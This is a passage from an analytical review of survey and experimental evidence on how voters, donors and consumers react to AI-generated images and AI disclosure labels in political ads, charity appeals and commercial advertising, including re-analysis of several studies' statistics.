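Most consultants (87%) accepted minimal edits to an ad, "such as adding an American flag in the background". Three-quarters of Verasight's respondents wanted disclosure whenever a campaign uses AI, even to edit its messages, so they might want these minimal edits disclosed too.

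Of these surveys, only the AAPC's has repeated its questions about specific uses, which it first asked 200 members in spring 2025. The share who thought the disclosed quote ethical rose from 42% to 48%, but that could be chance, because the margin of error on a change between two surveys this small is nearly ten points. The share who thought the undisclosed version unethical fell from 84% to 76%, which is at the edge of what chance would produce. The AAPC concludes that growing use of AI hasn't changed members' ethical views. That may be premature, because the share calling a use unethical fell for five of the six uses and stayed level for the other.

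Growing use of AI could plausibly explain such a drift. Consultants who used AI every day were more likely to think the disclosed quote ethical (55%) than those who didn't (38%), and daily users rose from 34% of members to 57% in a year. If each group's views had stayed the same, that increase would have raised the overall figure by about four points, most of the six observed. The more relaxed consultants may also have taken up AI first, in which case using it didn't change anyone's mind.

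FiftyPlusOne reports that 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic ones thought it ethical to use AI to produce an ad from start to finish without disclosing it. With disclosure, the figures were 68% and 56%. FiftyPlusOne presents the consultants' survey as this year's, but the other AAPC figures it reports match the 2025 wave.

### Party and age

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats have similar views on regulating deepfakes. In the Maryland poll, 89% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted labels, and 85% and 83% wanted the ban. Further surveys of 19,564 adults in May and June found that majorities of both parties supported both proposals in all 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts.

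Republican voters do view AI in general more favorably than Democrats. In a New York Times and Siena University poll reported by FiftyPlusOne, 22% of Republican voters and 14% of Democrats thought AI was mostly good. Gallup found that 36% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats took a negative view of businesses using AI to make advertisements. This partly supports Travis Ridout's explanation for the Republican lead on the Wesleyan list. But Republican voters' comfort with AI doesn't seem to extend to deepfakes, which they are as willing as Democrats to ban.

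Consultants are more divided than voters. In the AAPC survey, 82% of Democratic members and 53% of Republican members wanted more government regulation of AI in campaigns. One Republican member complained that the states' deepfake laws were far too broad.

Age differences run in opposite directions for charities and commercial advertising. CharityTracker found older Britons significantly less willing than younger ones to accept AI images from charities. In Gallup's survey of Americans, 73% of those aged 18 to 29 called AI-generated people or voices in business advertising unacceptable, a much larger share than in any other age group. Nationality doesn't explain the difference, because younger Britons were also harsher than older ones about AI actors in commercials when YouGov asked in July 2026. Older people may object to charities in particular using AI, or the young may dislike AI itself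 while the old are wary of it because they don't use it. In CharityTracker's survey, 55% of people aged 65 and over had not used AI in the past year. Charities that appeal mainly to pensioners therefore can't rely on findings about commercial ads, nor can campaigns aimed at young voters rely on findings about charities.

### What a description leaves out

Respondents in these polls judged a sentence rather than an ad. One example of a real campaign ad is the one Jennifer Balkcom's campaign authorised in October 2026 against Jamie Ager, her Democratic opponent for a North Carolina seat in Congress. According to Bitzer, it reused the opening of Ager's own ad and, apparently with AI, added a pride flag behind him and drag queens to the crowd, to depict him hosting a "drag queen barn dance". The claim seems to rest on a report that his farm hosted a fantasy festival in 2019. The ad carried no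 AI disclaimer.

The ad put a flag behind a candidate, which seems like the minimal edit that 87% of consultants accepted, but it also showed him at an event that never took place, which seems like what 85% of the Catawba respondents would outlaw. We therefore can't tell from the polls how voters would have judged it. Some would have laughed, and some would have taken it as a fair comment on the festival.

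People may also accept a use of AI but trust the advertiser less for it. In YouGov's *Half of Britons have seen AI-generated actors in ads* (2026), 45% of 2,012 UK adults said that AI actors in commercials were acceptable for humour, and 44% accepted them as background characters. But 78% said they would trust a brand less for using AI-generated actors, so at least 23% must have both accepted them for humour and said they would trust the brand less. A charity that treats CharityTracker's 40% as permission could lose trust in the same way.

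The 78% has its own weakness because it relies on respondents predicting their own feelings, which people do poorly. The question also tells them that the actors are AI, which an unlabelled ad wouldn't. Experiments avoid these problems by showing people the image and then asking what they think of the sender.

"AI-generated" doesn't mean the same thing to everyone either. YouGov's phrase "videos using AI-generated content" covers both a film made entirely by a model and a real interview with one generated map. The Maryland summary describes deepfakes as AI-generated images, video and audio, with no mention of a real person, so a respondent could have taken the proposed ban to cover Cornyn's "Taxula" or even a generated sunset. Another may have pictured a forged confession, and the 82% includes both.

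The samples have limits too. The Maryland team surveyed people who had signed up for online panels and weighted their answers to match the population. Weighting can correct for age or education, but not for whatever makes people volunteer for surveys, which may well include being comfortable with technology. The AP-NORC Center recruits its panel by random selection, which makes it less prone to this problem, but in the summer of 2026 it asked 1,036 Americans about AI information in general, not about ads. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 20% said it was easy to check whether AI-generated information was accurate.

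The most serious gap in the survey questions is that they rarely specify what the advertiser would use instead of an AI image. People who reject an AI picture of a refugee may be imagining a real photograph taken with the refugee's consent, when the actual alternatives may be a stock photograph of a model, a drawing, or no picture. Amnesty International generated its images of Colombian protesters because real protesters might face reprisals. If YouGov had included that reason in its question, it would probably have softened some answers.

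The same applies to elections, where campaigns have long hired actors to play worried parents and laid-off workers. One Republican consultant told the AAPC that "AI dramatizations are ethically no different than actors", and voters might object to actors as well if a pollster asked. Some of the 69% who rejected fictional beneficiaries may be objecting to the fiction, and would say the same about an actor in a photograph. To separate objections to fiction from objections to AI, a pollster would have to ask about the same invented person played by an actor and generated by a model.

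## Do AI images lower support for a charity or a cause?

Experimental results are more mixed than poll results. The harm is clearest when charities disclose that AI made their appeals. Realistic AI pictures of climate disasters did little good and may have done some harm, while AI pictures of pleasant, car-free streets raised support for a transport policy. Very few researchers have checked whether people actually give less money.

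### Three experiments with climate disasters

The most detailed evidence comes from Bünzli and Eppler, whose three experiments involved 2,580 Americans. In Study 1, 534 people read a short call for climate action. One group saw only the text. A second group also saw a realistic Midjourney picture of a flooded city resembling New York, Miami or Los Angeles, and a third saw the text with a simplified, schematic picture of a similar flood, made with ChatGPT. Study 2 repeated this design with 552 people and new pictures of wildfires, hurricanes and coastal flooding. Study 3 reused the realistic pictures from Study 2 and compared text alone with text plus either an unlabelled picture or one labelled as "created by artificial intelligence".

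Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales, ending up with a score for their willingness to make personal sacrifices for the climate.

The researchers expected each picture to have two opposing effects. A picture of a drowned city makes people frightened, sad, guilty or despairing, which tends to make them more willing to accept sacrifices. But the same picture can also seem manipulative. People then feel that the message threatens their freedom, which triggers reactance (anger and counter-arguing) and makes them less willing to accept sacrifices.

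To measure the two effects, Bünzli and Eppler fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions. Each link has a path coefficient, the number of points by which one answer changes when the thing before it rises by one point. Multiplying the coefficients along a chain gives that chain's contribution to willingness. In Study 1 the realistic flood raised negative emotions by 1.05 points, and each point of emotion went with 0.43 more willingness:

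1.05 × 0.43 = +0.45

It also raised the sense of threatened freedom by 0.83. Each point of threat went with 0.54 more reactance, and each point of reactance with 0.70 less willingness:

0.83 × 0.54 × (−0.70) = −0.31

About two-thirds of the emotional gain therefore disappeared. In Study 3 the researchers also measured trust in the sender, which adds another chain. The table gives the same calculation for the groups whose average willingness they reported. (The sums use unrounded figures.)

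| Group, compared with text only | Through emotion | Through reactance | Through trust | Sum | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: realistic picture | +0.45 | −0.31 | not measured | +0.14 | +0.3 |
| Study 1: schematic picture | +0.30 | −0.03 | not measured | +0.27 | +0.4 |
| Study 3: took the picture for a photograph | +0.34 | −0.12 | no clear effect | +0.23 | +0.1 |
| Study 3: suspected AI or were unsure | +0.35 | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.5 |
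| Study 3: saw the AI label | +0.36 | −0.21 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.2 |

Neither gain in Study 1 was statistically significant by the usual standard, a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the picture made no difference. It was 0.059 for the schematic picture after adjusting for age, gender, politics and experience of disasters, and 0.093 for the realistic one. In Study 2 the schematic pictures lost their advantage because their emotional effect (+0.14) and their reactance effect (−0.14) cancelled out. The realistic pictures did slightly better, with an emotional effect of +0.35 and a reactance effect of −0.20, but willingness did not differ significantly between the three groups.

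The results may be weak partly because the audience was already convinced that climate change is dangerous. People in every group, including those who saw only text, rated its risks as high.

In the path calculation, random assignment covers only the first link in each chain, from the picture to the feeling. Participants reported their feelings and their willingness in the same sitting, and a committed environmentalist will probably report more fear, less anger and more willingness whichever version they see. This would make both chains look stronger than they are.

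It's also unclear how much of the reactance is due to AI. None of the three studies included a real photograph of a disaster, and ordinary pictures in charity ads can provoke the same resistance. *Facial Emotion in Charity Ads* (Koutsoupia, 2026) summarises research by In-Hye Kang and two colleagues in which distressed faces did not significantly increase giving compared with happy or neutral ones. The distressed faces aroused sympathy but also made people feel manipulated, and the two effects cancelled out.

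### The people who suspected AI

Bünzli and Eppler's main finding is that realistic AI disaster images reduce support when people suspect they are AI-generated. In Study 3, willingness averaged 4.8 among people who saw only text, 4.9 among those who took the unlabelled picture for a photograph, and 4.3 among those who thought it was AI-generated or weren't sure.

But people sorted themselves into the last two groups, so existing wariness of climate campaigners could explain part of the difference. The paths also give some reason for doubt, because for the suspecting group they add up to only −0.06, which leaves nearly all of the 0.5-point drop unexplained.

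There is a way round the problem, which is to put the two groups back together. The researchers recruited 1,533 people and assigned them at random to three versions, so about 510 must have seen the unlabelled picture. Of these, 148 took it for a photograph, which leaves about 360 who didn't. The average for everyone who saw it is then roughly

(148 × 4.9 + 360 × 4.3) ÷ 508 = 4.5.

That is 0.3 points below the text-only group, with a margin of error of about 0.2. Sorting can't have produced this gap, because the average includes everyone who saw the picture, whatever they thought of it. So the headline claim holds, but in a weaker form. In Study 3 the unlabelled picture probably lowered willingness by about 0.2 standard deviations, but the 0.5-point drop among suspicious viewers overstates the effect.

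Something other than reactance and lost trust seems to have caused it. If we combine the two groups' path sums in the same proportions, the model predicts almost no change, so around 0.3 points must have come from an effect that the model leaves out. One guess is that people objected to an environmental group using tools that use so much energy, as commenters did with WWF Denmark.

The result also changed between studies. People who saw the realistic picture averaged 4.5 in both Study 1 and Study 3, but the text-only group averaged 4.2 in Study 1 and 4.8 in Study 3, so the picture seemed to help slightly in Study 1 and hurt in Study 3. Study 2 used the same pictures as Study 3 and showed no significant drop, but it had fewer than 200 people per group and could easily have missed a difference of 0.3.

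### What the AI label added

People who saw the labelled picture averaged 4.6, compared with 4.8 for those who saw only text. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.101). But the margin of error is again about 0.2, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to a drop of 0.4, and the experiment doesn't show that labelled images are harmless.

Bünzli and Eppler emphasise that willingness fell significantly when viewers suspected AI and nobody had disclosed it. This does not show that a label prevents the drop. Willingness was 4.6 among everyone who saw a label and 4.3 among unlabelled viewers who suspected AI, but the second figure leaves out unlabelled viewers who were not suspicious. The fair comparison is with the whole unlabelled group, which scored 4.5, and a gap of 0.1 is well within chance.

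The same correction applies to the threat people felt to their freedom. It rose about twice as much among people who suspected AI (0.68) or saw the label (0.60) as among those who believed the picture was a photograph (0.33). But the average rise among everyone who saw the unlabelled picture was about 0.58, almost the same as with the label, probably because about seven in ten viewers already suspected AI or were unsure. The pictures had the dramatic lighting typical of image generators at the time. Newer AI images look more like photographs, so fewer people would suspect them, and a label would tell more people something they didn't know.

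The firmest result is that adding a labelled AI picture to the text lowered trust in the sender by 0.60 points on the seven-point scale, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The researchers excluded 34 people from the labelled group, too few to explain a fall of this size. A climate group that illustrates its appeal with a labelled AI image of a disaster should therefore expect to lose some trust, though it can't tell whether it will lose support.

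### Invented children and wildlife

Charities usually ask people to care about someone in particular, and knowing that the person's face is AI-generated seems to weaken empathy. *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads* (Arango, Singaraju and Niininen, 2023) reports three experiments on reactions to AI-generated children's faces. When people knew that a face was fake or AI-generated, they said they were less likely to donate. The paper attributes this to weaker empathy with the child, which led people to expect less guilt if they gave nothing and also affected how they perceived the emotion in the child's face.

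The flood picture, by contrast, stirred as much emotion when people knew or suspected it was AI-generated. In Study 3 of the climate experiments, it raised fear, sadness, guilt and despair by 1.07 points among people who took it for a photograph, 1.10 among those who suspected AI and 1.11 among those who saw the label. The difference is probably in what the viewer feels sorry for. A generated flood stands for floods that could happen to anyone, including the viewer, whereas the sympathy in a charity appeal is for a particular child, and the viewer has just learned that this child doesn't exist.

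Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, studied whether people believed a charity ad rather than whether they felt sympathy. In their first study, 226 Americans saw an ad with an AI picture of a person in need, and half of them also saw a notice that AI had generated it. Ad credibility averaged 4.19 out of 7 without the notice and 3.56 with it, and opinions of the ad fell from 3.85 to 3.33. Baek and colleagues attribute the fall in opinion to the fall in credibility. Only the notice varied, so this is the cleanest test of disclosure in a charity ad, though a small one.

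Their second study used an appeal for the conservation charity WWF. Every version had the same kind of AI-generated picture, but the credit line read either "Generated by artificial intelligence" or, falsely, "Generated by a professional wildlife photographer". The 360 participants also rated how human-like they thought AI was, from 0 to 100. The AI credit lowered the ad's credibility by about 1.4 points among people who saw AI as machine-like, and by 0.6 among those who saw it as more human-like.

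Baek and colleagues conclude that seeing AI as human-like reduces the penalty. That may be true, but participants saw the ad before they rated how human-like AI is, so the credit line could have influenced their ratings. People who see AI as human-like may also just like AI more, which could explain the result.

The two teams' mechanisms are compatible, since viewers could find an ad less believable and also feel less for the child in it. Researchers who measure only one of these effects will tend to attribute the whole drop in support to it.

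### Giving a reason

In the second of their three experiments, Arango and colleagues compared several motives a charity might have for using AI images and found that charities can benefit from making an ethical motive prominent. According to New Neuromarketing's *From Pixels to Emotion or Fake it Till You Make It*, the wording that did best was "AI-generated image. Help us protect children's privacy". Donation intentions still stayed below those for real pictures of children.

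That shortfall matters less if the charity had no good photograph to use. The third experiment looked at extraordinary circumstances, which New Neuromarketing describes as emergencies such as disaster relief. People considered AI images acceptable in these cases, and the images were likely to do about as well as real ones. Viewers seem to make allowances when a photograph would be hard to get. Amnesty International made much the same argument about its images of Colombian protesters, but did not include it on the label.

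Russell James of Texas Tech University summarises more recent evidence, a 2026 paper by Zhao, Zhou and Chen, in MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding*. People who learned that a charity had used AI to write its appeal, or for routine fundraising work, were less inclined to give. They thought the charity less authentic and more interested in financial targets than in helping people. In a follow-up test, the negative effect disappeared when the charity explained that it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children".

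This is a little surprising, because the explanation is about money, which is what people suspected the charity of caring about. Presumably it worked because it said who would benefit from the savings. The appeals in those tests disclosed AI writing or office work, so it's only a reasonable guess that the same sentence would help an appeal that uses an AI-generated photograph.

In one test by Zhao and colleagues, people could pay whatever they liked for a canvas bag, with the money going to a children's charity. Disclosing AI lowered payments when the charity offered the bag, but not when a company did. Studies that find no penalty in commercial ads therefore offer charities little reassurance.

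### Pictures of a better street

The best result for AI images comes from Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*. They asked Americans about an invented transport bill that would expand public transport, widen pavements and build bus and bike lanes. They worded it to be ambitious and provocative, as real proposals of this kind often are.

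For each part of the bill, people saw a picture of a well-known American street, such as the I-35 highway in Austin, Texas, and were then shown or told how it would look after the changes. A randomly chosen third got a written description, another third a simple cartoon, and the rest a photorealistic AI edit of the same street. The researchers did not tell anyone that AI had produced the pictures.

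Among the 1,486 people in the first study's analysis, average support on a scale of 1 to 10 was 5.4 with the description, 6.0 with the cartoon and 6.4 with the AI picture. Support was clearly higher with the AI picture than with the text, but only 0.4 points higher than with the cartoon, and the two kinds of picture also differed in colour and other features. The team registered a plan in advance to repeat the study with about 1,500 new people and different pictures, and got the same result.

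Republicans, who usually oppose such bills, responded most to the AI picture in the first study. Their support averaged 4.8 with the AI picture, against 3.7 with text and 3.5 with the cartoon. With the AI picture, 32.5% (27 of 83) said they would sign a petition for the bill, against 17.6% (18 of 102) with text. These groups are small, so the percentages could easily change in a larger sample. Republicans responded similarly in the second study, but not all of the differences were significant.

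Realistic detail seems to have helped people imagine the bill's outcomes. In the second study, they rated how well they could picture them at 8.4 out of 10 with the AI image, 7.0 with text and 6.6 with the cartoon. With the AI image, they were also more likely to think the bill would improve their own lives. In the climate experiments, however, realism made the disaster more upsetting and the appeal more irritating.

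Bünzli and Eppler draw the same contrast between pictures of solutions and pictures of disasters. It fits the better reception of WWF UK's painted landscapes and Breast Cancer Now's "Gallery of Hope". Showing the future can't be the only reason those pictures were better received, because a flooded Miami is also a picture of the future. A picture of a pleasant street shows people what they would get in return for their support, while a picture of a flood mostly shows them what will happen if they refuse, which is easier to see as a threat.

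But the two experiments differ in other ways too. Dubey and colleagues asked about support for a bill, which requires no sacrifice from the respondent, while Bünzli and Eppler asked about personal sacrifices. The "before" and "after" format also made it obvious that the car-free street didn't exist yet, so viewers who spotted the AI would have had less reason to feel tricked. And Dubey and colleagues didn't measure trust, so we don't know whether anyone thought less of the people behind the bill.

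*Can AI-Generated Ads With Future Predictions Drive Higher Donations Than Human-Created Ads?* (Song and Song, 2026) reports four studies in which people generally found AI-generated donation ads less credible than human-made ones and were less willing to donate. The gap narrowed when the ads included predictions about the future. When the predictions were concrete, people found the AI ads more credible than the human-made ones and were more willing to donate.

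Song and Song's explanation is that people think of AI as good at planning and calculating but unable to feel, so they distrust it when it appeals to their sympathy and trust it when it makes a forecast. If that is right, charities should be careful about relying on that trust. Making an ad with AI doesn't make its predictions more accurate, and a donor who gives because they believe it does has been misled, even if the ad is clearly labeled as AI-generated.

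### Why the results differ

Dividing each difference by its standard deviation puts some of these experiments on a common scale.

| Experiment | What researchers compared | Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey and colleagues, first study | Unlabelled AI street against text | Support for the bill | +0.3 |
| Dubey and colleagues, first study | Unlabelled AI street against cartoon | Support for the bill | +0.1 |
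| Bünzli and Eppler, Study 1 | Unlabelled realistic flood against text | Willingness to sacrifice | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Bünzli and Eppler, Study 3 | Unlabelled disaster against text | Willingness to sacrifice | −0.2 |
| Bünzli and Eppler, Study 3 | Labelled disaster against text | Willingness to sacrifice | −0.1 (could be chance) |
| Baek and colleagues, first study | AI notice against no notice | Ad credibility | −0.4 |
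| Baek and colleagues, third study | AI credit against photographer credit | Ad credibility | −0.7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the AI image is compared with. In the last two rows, the gap is nearly twice as large when the alternative is a professional photographer's image, though the ads and the people also differ. Some of the 0.7 is probably a bonus for the photographer, whom viewers may imagine waiting for hours in the cold, rather than a penalty for AI. A charity choosing between an AI image and no image needs a comparison with text. The climate and transport experiments lack the comparison with photographs that a charity needs if it is choosing between an AI image and its own photographs.

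The effect also depends on what is measured. Credibility fell more than people's willingness to act, which makes sense because a notice about AI makes them doubt the ad first. People can rate an ad lower and still support the cause, particularly if they already supported it.

Suspicion matters most when an image is presented as a record of real events. The same may be true of commercial display ads, where AI images got more clicks only if they didn't look like AI, according to *AI in disguise*. Openly artificial pictures avoid some of this suspicion. In a test of messages about emotional support animals, viewers could tell that a cartoon of children cuddling cats was AI-generated, but its joke ("Save a Bird, Adopt a Cat") won them over, according to University of Cincinnati's *How AI might help nonprofits* (2025). Their response may be due mostly to the joke rather than to the cartoon's openly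 artificial look.

### Do people give less money?

Nearly all of these results are about opinions and intentions. The exceptions are few, and each has a serious gap.

Baek and colleagues came closest to a proper test in their third study. They told 180 people that some would receive a $2 bonus and asked how much of it they would give to WWF if chosen. People who saw the AI credit offered $1.20 on average, compared with $1.61 for those who saw the photographer credit. The researchers then paid out for 36 people, so the choices had real consequences. The 41-cent gap is about a quarter of the larger gift, but it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the money was a windfall, which people give away more easily than their own.

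The published standard deviations are also wrong. Baek and colleagues report $1.32 and $1.35, but when every gift is between $0 and $2, the standard deviation can't be much more than $1, which is what it would be if half the people gave everything and half gave nothing. If the averages are right, the true spread must be smaller, and the result is stronger than they claimed. But an error in recording the gifts could have affected the averages too, so the 41-cent figure deserves some caution.

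*AI helps until you say it does*, by Niu, Wang and colleagues, measured donations in response to fundraising letters. Letters written by AI and letters written by people raised donations by similar amounts, but the gain disappeared when the researchers disclosed that AI was involved, whether it had written the letter or only edited it. If pictures work the same way, a charity that discloses using AI to brighten the sky in a real photograph could lose as much in donations as one that discloses using it to generate the whole scene. That isn't certain, since people may care more about whether a picture is real than about who edited a letter.

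There is even less evidence on image ads in normal use. MarketSmart reports that Zhao and colleagues ran the same charity appeal with the same image on Facebook, with and without a note that the image was AI-generated, and that the note cut clicks by about 25%. However, Facebook's software may have shown the two versions to different kinds of people, and clicks don't necessarily lead to donations.

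Charity Right's trial is the only one here that tracked the money raised by image ads. Abbas reports near-identical revenue from ads that had the same wording, targeting and budget and ran during Ramadan. Many Muslims have already decided to give at that time, so the choice of picture may have mattered less than usual. The trial involved no disclosure until the campaign was over, so it can't show what would have happened if donors had known about the AI images.

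One reason for the shortage is that donations are rare, so a fair test needs a very large number of people. If 2% of the people who receive an emailed appeal donate, and an AI image cuts this to 1.8%, a charity testing 1,000 recipients per version would expect 20 donors against 18, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 75,000 recipients per version. University researchers rarely have lists that long, but the largest charities do, and on their own lists they can assign the versions at random instead of leaving the choice to an ad platform's software.

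## What does an AI label do to trust in an ad and its sponsor?

Charity appeals usually lost credibility, and sometimes clicks or donations, when the charity disclosed its use of AI. Researchers have run many more label experiments on election ads, social media posts and commercial ads than on charity appeals. People usually believe a labelled image or ad somewhat less, but the drop ranges from undetectable to about a third of a standard deviation. Labels often don't change what people share or what they think about a policy.

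### Labels on ads for invented candidates

In 2024 Scott Brennen of New York University's Center on Technology Policy and three co-authors showed about 1,000 people two ads each for invented county commission candidates. Brennen described the design in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Some ads had the label that Michigan requires, some had Florida's, and some had none. Each candidate was Republican, Democratic or of no clear party. Participants rated how appealing and trustworthy the candidates were and how accurate the ad was.

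Viewers rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when the ad had an AI label, but Brennen called the effects "pretty small", partly because many people missed the label. As many as 37% didn't recall seeing any wording about AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. If the label affected only the other 63%, its effect on them was about 1.6 times the average across all viewers.

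The team was surprised that labels lowered viewers' ratings of candidates from their own party and candidates with no party, but not candidates from the other party. Brennen thinks viewers already rated opposing candidates so low that the ratings had little room to fall. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a drop for those candidates. It split 1,000 people among three label versions and three party versions, leaving about 110 in each combination, so the margin of error on a comparison between two such groups is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If Brennen is right, a label hurts a campaign most among its own supporters, whom it needs for turnout and fundraising.

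When attack ads had no label, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. Adding a label lowered the attacker's ratings and left the target's unchanged. Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, which reposts a Washington Post story, quotes Brennen saying that viewers rated the target "more trustworthy, more appealing" than the attacker. So the label helped the target only by comparison, and did not repair any harm from the attack. This relative gain still matters in a two-candidate race, because an attacker who accepts some damage to their own image is counting on damaging the rival's more.

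### The consultants' study

The AAPC Foundation, which belongs to the political consultants' association, presented its own experiment in March 2026. It tested two versions of an ad in which a fictional mayoral candidate promotes himself and criticises his opponent. The script was the same, but in one version AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups saw each version with or without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, approval fell sharply as soon as the words appeared, and viewers became more distrustful even when the ad contained no AI content.

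The ad made without AI is the most informative part of the design. People who dislike a labelled AI ad might be reacting to a stiff face or an odd voice, but the ordinary ad had neither, so the label alone must have caused the distrust. A campaign that had to label a trivial use of AI, such as a brightened sky, might therefore lose about as much trust as one that generated its candidate's whole performance.

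Neither Campaigns & Elections nor FiftyPlusOne's summary reports how far approval fell or how many viewers took part. Julie Sweet, the AAPC's director of advocacy, calls the result a "penalty on trust and credibility and believability", but that could describe a loss of 0.1 standard deviations or one of 0.5. Moment-by-moment ratings can also pick up a dip that lasts only a few seconds, which wouldn't necessarily affect how viewers felt about the candidate when the ad ended.

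The AAPC also has an interest in the answer, because its members make the ads that have to carry these labels. Its *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026) promotes the experiment as the first "practitioner-led" controlled study of its kind. The notes to Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect* call it the first empirical research on how AI disclosures in political ads affect voter trust, although Brennen's team had published its results in 2024.

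The foundation says it chose the most generic wording that any state law requires. But that wording includes "manipulated", which is harsher than "AI-generated" and probably made the penalty look larger than it would have with a plainer label.

### How much the wording matters

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared different label wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. One image appeared to show Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. Participants first said how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post. After unrelated tasks meant to distract them, they said whether they believed the post's claim.

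The first experiment used four labels, each with a line of explanation. "AI-Generated" meant media "generated using artificial intelligence", "Artificial" meant edited or digitally altered content, "Manipulated" meant media that was "altered, manipulated, or fabricated", and "False" meant that independent fact-checkers had reviewed the content. Labels in the second experiment described how the image was made (with AI or by unspecified digital alteration), warned that it "could mislead people", or did both.

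Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, ran a similar test in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Everyone saw 12 posts, half with AI images and half with real news photographs, and said whether the event in each had taken place. One group saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the AI images, another saw "Misleading" on three, and a third saw no labels.

| Experiment | Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
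|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first | "AI-Generated" | −0.14 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first | "False" | −0.23 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first | "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, second | Digitally altered, and could mislead | −0.28 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, second | Made with AI, and could mislead | −0.34 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | "AI-generated" | −0.27 |
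| Pawelczyk and colleagues | "Misleading" | −0.28 |

In the first experiment, the label "Manipulated" cut belief about twice as much as "AI-Generated", a gap larger than chance would easily produce. Neither effect was large. If belief follows a bell curve, the middle viewer who saw "AI-Generated" would be at about the 44th percentile of people who saw no label, and the middle viewer who saw "Manipulated" would be at about the 39th.

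Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between their two labels, possibly because the text under "Misleading" also told people that the post contained AI media. Their "AI-generated" label cut belief nearly twice as much as Wittenberg's, but the margins of error overlap, so the true effects could be the same. There are also reasons to expect a real difference, since the German participants answered without an intervening task and more people had heard of AI fakes by 2025.

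Brennen's team also found that a label's wording affected how people thought the video was made. Michigan's label refers to manipulation "by technical means" and doesn't mention AI, while Florida's says that generative AI made all or part of the video. People who saw Michigan's label tended to assume ordinary video editing, as did people who saw no label. A voter can therefore learn from Michigan's wording that something in the ad is false without learning that AI was involved.

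Short labels also leave viewers to guess how much of the ad AI made. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted such headlines even when they were true or written by a person, because readers assumed that AI had done everything. More detail might prevent this. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), participants found detailed labels on AI images clearer and more trustworthy than basic ones, and were no less willing to engage with the posts. But that study concerned trust in the label, and a label people trust could still make them trust the sponsor less.

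An AI label may reduce trust less if it also credits a human. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes a Swedish student project in which interviewees aged 18 to 30 trusted ads "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones, which they called cheap and lazy. A campaign could exploit this by using the first phrase for an ad that a person barely checked.

### Whether anyone sees the label

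A label can't affect trust if nobody notices it. In the AAPC Foundation's study, trust fell measurably when the label was in large type, but many viewers missed it in small type. Some of Wittenberg's participants said they missed a banner directly below the only post they saw. Labels on real ads can be even fainter. Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics searched ad archives by hand for "a small, gray line" reading "digitally created", according to the center's *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*.

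How visible the labels were also explains much of the best-known finding that labels are harmless. The research company MediaScience showed 900 Americans video ads with a text label in the first three seconds, in seconds four to six, or throughout, with an icon throughout, or with no label. TV Tech reports that no label significantly changed brand choice, brand attitude, liking for the ad or several other measures. MediaScience's chief executive, Duane Varan, concluded that advertisers "do not need to be afraid of the label".

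The published figures show why the result is weaker than that. TV Tech lists scores for "ad memory" of 36 for the ad without a label, 46 for early text, 40 for delayed text, 49 for continuous text and 38 for the icon. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* gives three of the same figures, 49%, 46% and 38%, as the shares of viewers who were aware that AI had made the ad. TV Tech's own percentages support ContentGrip's description. It reports that early text raised awareness of AI by 28% and continuous text by 36%, which are the increases from 36 to 46 and from 36 to 49.

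So even the most effective label informed only about 13 viewers in 100 who wouldn't otherwise have known. Suppose that learning about the AI lowered a viewer's opinion of the brand by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect. The average for the whole group would then fall by only

0.13 × 0.5 = 0.065 standard deviations.

If MediaScience divided its 900 participants equally, 180 people saw each version, and the margin of error on a comparison between two versions was about 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment could easily have missed the loss. MediaScience also developed MediaPET.ai, an AI video platform that was part of the study, so it has a commercial interest in reassuring advertisers, as the AAPC has an interest in alarming lawmakers.

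The icon was the most popular format, preferred by 42% of participants, but it informed the fewest. An advertiser who wanted to comply with a labelling rule while informing as few viewers as possible would therefore choose the icon, and could defend the choice by citing its popularity.

In *The Cost of Transparency*, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) found that viewers' opinions of the ad and the brand suffered more when the label appeared before the ad started, and when its wording suggested more automation. Their biometric measurements showed that viewers looked at labels early, at the expense of the persuasive parts of the ad. The AAPC Foundation similarly found that people paid closer attention once the label appeared and then judged the message more harshly.

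### Belief, opinions and clicks

People can doubt a post and still pass it on. The "AI-Generated" label lowered stated willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in Wittenberg's first experiment and by 0.07 in the second, and neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. The three labels in the first experiment that didn't mention AI all reduced it. People share things because they are funny or shocking as well as because they are true, and learning that a picture is AI-generated doesn't make it less funny. The labels "False" and "Manipulated" suggest that sharing the post might be embarrassing or harmful.

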